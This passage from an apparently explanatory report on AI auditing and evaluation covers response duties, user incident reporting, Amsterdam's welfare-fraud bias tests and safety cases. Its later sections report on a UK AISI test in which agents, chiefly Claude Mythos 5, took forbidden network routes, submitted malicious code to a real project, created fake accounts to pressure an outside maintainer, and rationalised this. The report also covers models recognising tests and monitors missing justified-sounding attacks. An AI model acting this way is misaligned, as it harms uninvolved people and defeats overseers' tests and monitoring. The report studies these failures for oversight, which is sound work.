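The interviews are better evidence of what auditors lack. Practitioners wanted to work with the people a system affects, but didn't always have the means. Many struggled to get data. One, at a civil-society group, told Ojewale and colleagues, "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data". Companies that give researchers access often ask in advance what they plan to study, which gives the companies a chance to prepare. Auditors who collect data themselves write programs to copy it from websites, and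 these programs break when the sites change.

Better tools would help with some of this, particularly with finding harms that nobody has thought to measure. But the power to demand data or a reply has to come from a contract or a law.

### What other industries require

The Belfer Center study also compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal arrangements for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies' responses more consistent. Some American examples show how much such duties differ:

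| Field | What triggers the duty | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | A manufacturer learns of a serious and unexpected side effect | It reports the case to the regulator within 15 days |
| Aviation, after an investigation | The accident investigator sends the Department of Transportation a safety recommendation | The department replies in writing within 90 days, with reasons if it refuses |
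| Aviation, unsafe equipment | The regulator issues an airworthiness directive | Nobody may fly the aircraft except in compliance with the directive |
| Accounting | Inspectors criticise an audit firm's quality controls | The firm has 12 months to fix them, or the oversight board publishes the criticism |

The airworthiness directive is the strongest of these and the hardest to copy. It needs a regulator with the expertise to specify the repair and the authority to ground the aircraft. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can change or withdraw it for every user at once, while an airline has to repair each aircraft. But nobody can recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of private machines. Fixing a model is also harder to confirm than replacing an aircraft part, because a developer can rarely prove that it has closed every route to a dangerous answer. A legal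 duty to eliminate jailbreaks would be impossible to meet, so a duty to reduce them to a stated level, with a retest, makes more sense.

Under the accounting rule, part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, criticism of a firm's controls becomes public only if the firm fails to repair them within twelve months. This gives firms a reason to fix problems rather than argue about them. AI companies might accept such an arrangement more readily than immediate publication. But twelve months is too long for AI, since a developer may have replaced the model by then. Confidentiality would also keep customers from learning about a weakness while they were exposed to it.

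The duty to reply would transfer most easily, because it doesn't require agreement on how safe a model should be. A developer would have to state by a deadline whether it had fixed the problem, planned to fix it or rejected the finding, and why. Failing to reply would be a breach, and future studies like the Belfer Center's could count rejected findings separately from fixes.

The Belfer Center's figures suggest that serious reports would not overwhelm companies. Its 179 significant-risk findings came from three and a half years of reports, or about four a month across all the developers. A legal duty would probably encourage more people to submit findings, and companies could object that they would be overwhelmed by trivial ones, so somebody would have to screen the submissions.

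A developer can respond to findings without exposing details that help attackers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the developer and an oversight body both receive an assessor's full report, including confidential information, so that the developer has to answer for any corrective action. The public would get a structured statement of what the assessors examined, the overall result and its limits. A business that uses the developer's model would receive the findings relevant to its own system, but not the developer's trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues want more to be public, noting that publishing recommendations beside the developer's responses can support accountability and that a detailed report lets readers judge whether the promised action is adequate.

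Voluntary commitments are moving faster than law. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that leading AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. A board can order fixes that a safety team can't, so the reviews may matter as much as the auditors if the auditors' findings reach the board.

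### Reports from the people affected

Assessors can only report what they think to test, and some problems appear only when many people use a system. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users complained that the model flattered them. It endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update by 29 April, about a week after the complaints began.

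*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue for a formal reporting system. Examples of the flattery spread on social media because it affected almost everyone and made for funny screenshots, but a duller fault that affected only a few hundred people would not spread that way. Existing incident databases don't fill this gap because they mostly collect news events about many different AI systems, which reveal little about how any one system behaves.

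Under the proposal, people affected by a particular system report their experiences of it. An administrator combines the reports over time to look for patterns, and acts when certain patterns appear. The lender could decide, for example, that if it receives 20 reports of the same wrong interest rate in a week, it will switch off the chatbot's answers about rates. Deciding this in advance makes the reports harder to explain away.

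The model is the US system for reporting adverse events after vaccination. A single report of heart inflammation after a vaccine is weak evidence that the vaccine caused it, because some people develop it anyway. If reports are more frequent than usual, as they were for COVID-19 vaccines, officials investigate further and notify the people concerned. Dai and colleagues also describe a hospital that collects clinicians' reports about an AI note-taking product. If the reports revealed errors with medicines that patients take on a schedule, the hospital could warn its staff and inform the developer.

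Loans are a harder case, because people differ in how readily they complain. Suppose 10,000 people apply to the lender, 2,000 of them from a minority group. A non-profit organisation receives 100 reports of unfair refusals, 40 from the minority and 60 from everyone else. The reporting rates are 2 per cent and 0.75 per cent, so the minority reports unfair refusals about 2.7 times as often. But

reporting rate = rate of unfair refusals × share of those refused unfairly who report it

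The second factor could explain the whole difference if minority applicants were 2.7 times as likely to report the same treatment. If the reports are accurate and the organisation has good reason to think minority applicants are at most twice as likely to report, unfair refusals must be at least 1.3 times as common among them. That would justify demanding the lender's records, though it wouldn't prove discrimination.

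The reporting system would also miss people who don't know that software made the decision. The same problem undermines complaints about hiring tools in New York. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend telling people when they are subject to algorithmic systems and setting standard procedures for reporting and responding to harm. A rival or a campaign could also submit hundreds of false reports.

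What happens to the reports depends partly on who runs the reporting system. OpenAI could withdraw its update within days because it controlled the model, but a company that collects complaints about its own product can also bury them. An outside organisation, like the assessors in the Belfer Center's study, can publish the pattern but can't change the model. It would need a regulator's backing, or at least a rule requiring the company to reply.

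## What do the methods show when several are applied to one system?

Suppose the lender's chatbot withstands red teaming, its scoring model passes a bias audit and its explanations look sensible. These results are reassuring only to the extent that each method could have caught problems the others missed. Two recent cases, a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam and a British test of AI hacking, are documented well enough to show how one method's results corrected another's.

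### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

In 2021 Amsterdam began an experiment in using AI to detect welfare fraud ethically, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025). The city's model, Smart Check, gave each welfare application a risk score and flagged those with high scores for investigation. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes how the model used municipal records such as addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims. Caseworkers had previously decided on their own which applications to investigate, and the city hoped the model would help them investigate fewer people needlessly.

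Other public bodies had taken much less care. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

Amsterdam used explanations as one safeguard. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register says that Smart Check shows which data led to each label. A caseworker could question a label based on, say, an out-of-date address. But explanations of individual labels can't reveal bias between groups, so the city also ran bias tests.

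Those tests found bias, and the city revised the model. The city concentrated on false positives (people the model wrongly flagged) and on disparities by nationality and ethnicity. New York's impact ratio, by contrast, does not measure whether a selection was correct.

Amsterdam's remedy was to reweight the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others when the model learned. Suppose a city has records of 1,000 past applications, and caseworkers marked these for investigation:

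| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch applicants | 80 of 300 | 40 of 300 | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| Foreign applicants | 60 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| All | 140 of 500 (28%) | 140 of 500 (28%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) |

A standard method gives each record the weight

number expected if nationality made no difference ÷ actual number

At the overall rate of 28 per cent, caseworkers would have marked 112 foreign applicants instead of 160, so each of the 160 records gets a weight of 112/160, or 0.7. Marked Dutch applicants get 168/120, or 1.4. Unmarked foreign applicants get 1.2 and unmarked Dutch applicants 0.9. In the weighted data, the marking rate is 28 per cent for both groups.

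But the rates for men and women, which were equal before, are now 26.3 and 29.6 per cent. Most of the marked Dutch applicants were women, so doubling the weight of those cases relative to the marked foreign ones raised the women's rate. A model trained on the weighted data would tend to learn that difference. These numbers are invented, but Amsterdam faced a similar trade-off. Reweighting made some progress on nationality and ethnicity, but the model did worse in other respects.

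The city nevertheless believed it had succeeded. When a reporter requested the code and documents in 2023, the city released everything at once and was confident that the model was fair, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

From April to July 2023, the city tried Smart Check on real applications. In an article republished by the Pulitzer Center, the journalists who investigated the project report that the system was still not fair and effective in the pilot. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the model.

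The pilot could correct the earlier tests because it used new applicants. A test on past records reproduces any flaws in them. If caseworkers used to investigate one group more often, they will have found more errors in that group, and the difference will look real in both the model's predictions and its bias test. But even a pilot can't show whom the model missed unless staff also investigate some people it did not flag.

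None of these methods could settle whether Amsterdam should score welfare applicants at all. The Max Planck Society reports research in which even a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased people's trust in such systems, and those affected still fundamentally rejected them. Perfect results on Amsterdam's bias tests could still have left that objection unanswered. The researchers recommend involving vulnerable groups in the design.

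### A hacking test that reached outsiders

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could hack into simulated networks. It had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the most severe case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting the code. The maintainer never did, and AISI found no resulting harm.

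According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team discovered the problem by noticing unusual data transfers leaving the research systems on 28 July, not from the test's own results. Staff then reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent.

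The review also found faults in the test, which an investigator who studied only the model would have missed. Some versions forbade the agent to use the network it needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of ten runs with these flawed instructions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI accepted that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

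The transcripts suggested that Mythos 5 might have innocently mistaken real people for characters in the exercise, because it called the people it was targeting "personas". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI still did not know when the agent had understood that its actions were real. If the model had simply not known this, telling it should have stopped it.

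### Replaying the incident with different facts

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the full record of an agent's work with a summary, and the agent continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people.

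From each version, the researchers let the model continue its task in a simulation with no internet access, and separately asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the rules allowed it. They ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparation for an attack as continuing it. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

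These samples are small. A result of 25 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate as low as 89 per cent, and 3 out of 25 with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. Even a rate of 89 per cent is enough to reject the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because nobody had told it the maintainer was real.

The model may partly have been following its own notes, an explanation the replays don't fully exclude. The edited summary still contained a ranked list of next steps that included the attack, even when one clarification stated that this route would not lead to the goal. The list can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 5.5 received the same kind of summary and never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that developers would usually put limits on a task in the main instructions, where a model might give them more weight.

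### What the model said and what it did

Interviewing Mythos 5 would have been a poor way to predict its behaviour, since it could give the right answer about the attack and then carry it out. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answer and action was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

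The models' written reasoning was more informative, but it did not provide the support that the innocent explanation needed. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs contained any reasoning about harm. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was part of the exercise, on grounds that Järviniemi and colleagues judged invalid. In 90 per cent of its responses it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers have such a file. Some of its arguments were circular, for example that the target could not be a stranger because the organisers would never permit an attack on one.

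The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", because the invalid arguments all favoured continuing. They also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn in the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated. A second model judged that the evidence Mythos 5 had seen in the meantime suggested a real maintainer in 18 of the runs and a simulated one in only one.

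The errors all ran in one direction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The maintainer was in fact real, so readers were less likely to think an argument for that conclusion was invalid. The trend over time is more convincing, because the model's answers changed and the evidence mostly did not support the change.

### One incident or a general habit?

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models on them. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

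| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
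| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score, but their reasoning gives different grounds for expecting that score to last. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same disposition, or an easier target, might produce a different result. This could not be learned from the success rate alone. Opus 4.8's 8 per cent may also be too low, because the model ran out of room to continue in 153 of its 200 runs.

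Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 runs. The rule of three would put its failure rate below 1 per cent, but the runs were three repeats of each challenge, so the upper bound lies somewhere between 1 and 3 per cent. A larger doubt is that the newer Anthropic models suspected the challenge was a test of their alignment (whether they would act as intended) much more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs.

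AISI and Anthropic agree that the newer models did better but differ on why. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test. Settling this would require measuring what cheema calls evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes someone is testing it.

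GPT-6 Astra poses the opposite problem. In 89 per cent of runs, its reasoning correctly described its tool results as fabricated, so it might attack less often if it thought the targets were real. But Mythos 5 had also treated real targets as simulated, so Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when a model describes its situation as a simulation. They cite OpenAI's finding that this belief appeared in 0.76 per cent of its models' real internal work.

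The cause is unknown. The researchers suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusions let it finish its tasks, but they could not test this because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained it.

### When do several methods count as several?

Two methods support each other to the extent that they would fail for different reasons. Suppose an unfair scoring model faces two bias tests. There is a 20 per cent chance that the lender's records conceal the unfairness, in which case no test on them can find it. If the records are sound, each test has a 90 per cent chance of catching the problem. The unfair model's chances of passing are:

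- one test: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28 per cent
- two tests on the same records: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1² = 20.8 per cent
- two tests on separately collected records: 0.28² = 7.8 per cent

If a fair model always passes, one clean result cuts the odds of unfairness by a factor of 3.6. A second clean result raises that factor to only 4.8 if it comes from a test on the same records, but to 12.8 if the records are new. This is why Amsterdam's pilot was valuable. Like the faulty records, a model's ability to recognise tests can spoil every test at once.

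The July investigation was strongest where its methods drew on different evidence. Network monitoring caught the incident without relying on anything the model wrote. In the replays, the researchers then changed the facts and measured the model's behaviour, which let them check its account of itself.

Other parts of the evidence overlap. Claude Opus 5 ran the simulations, classified the results and was also one of the models under test, so any blind spot it has could affect every comparison. Järviniemi and colleagues don't report how often its classifications were wrong. AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the same incident, but they discussed their findings with each other. Their agreement about what Mythos 5 did is solid, since both had the transcripts, but their agreement about why it did so counts for less than two independent opinions would. METR is to carry out a further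 review.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can make the same mistake as the model. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the reasoning made the attack sound acceptable. A second monitor reading the same text would have helped little.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case, the kind of structured argument that OpenAI wants outsiders to examine, starts with the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides this into smaller claims that together would establish it, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. For a hacking test like AISI's, the argument might be that serious harm to outsiders is very unlikely because three things would all have to go wrong:

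1. The agent tries to attack someone outside the test.
2. The attack gets past the barriers around the test.
3. Nobody notices in time to stop it.

Red teaming and simulations provide evidence about how often an agent leaves its permitted scope, attacks on the barriers test how often they fail, and drills with planted attacks test how often monitoring misses an attack. If an agent leaves its permitted scope in 20 per cent of runs, the barriers fail in 2 per cent of those cases and monitoring misses 10 per cent of what gets through, the chance of an unnoticed attack is 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.1, or one in 2,500 runs.

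Each figure has to be right for the step where it is used. The 10 per cent must be the monitor's miss rate for attacks that get past the barriers, not for attacks in general. If the monitor relies on the model's reasoning, and the model justifies those attacks in its reasoning, the monitor might miss nearly all of them, and the risk would be closer to one in 250. Writing the argument down makes this kind of dependence easier to find. It would also have exposed the weakness in the July set-up, where open internet access left the second step with little protection. AISI has since stopped allowing internet access in these tests, and says the environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

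One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. Four smaller claims support it, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training that the current models received, and an assessment of their behaviour. A separate claim is that safeguards would probably limit the harm if that main claim were wrong. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could weaken several of the claims at once.

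An outside reviewer can challenge the steps of such an argument, but can challenge the evidence only with access to it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that part of the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence Anthropic described, but could not inspect that evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. METR expects different terms for its future reviews.
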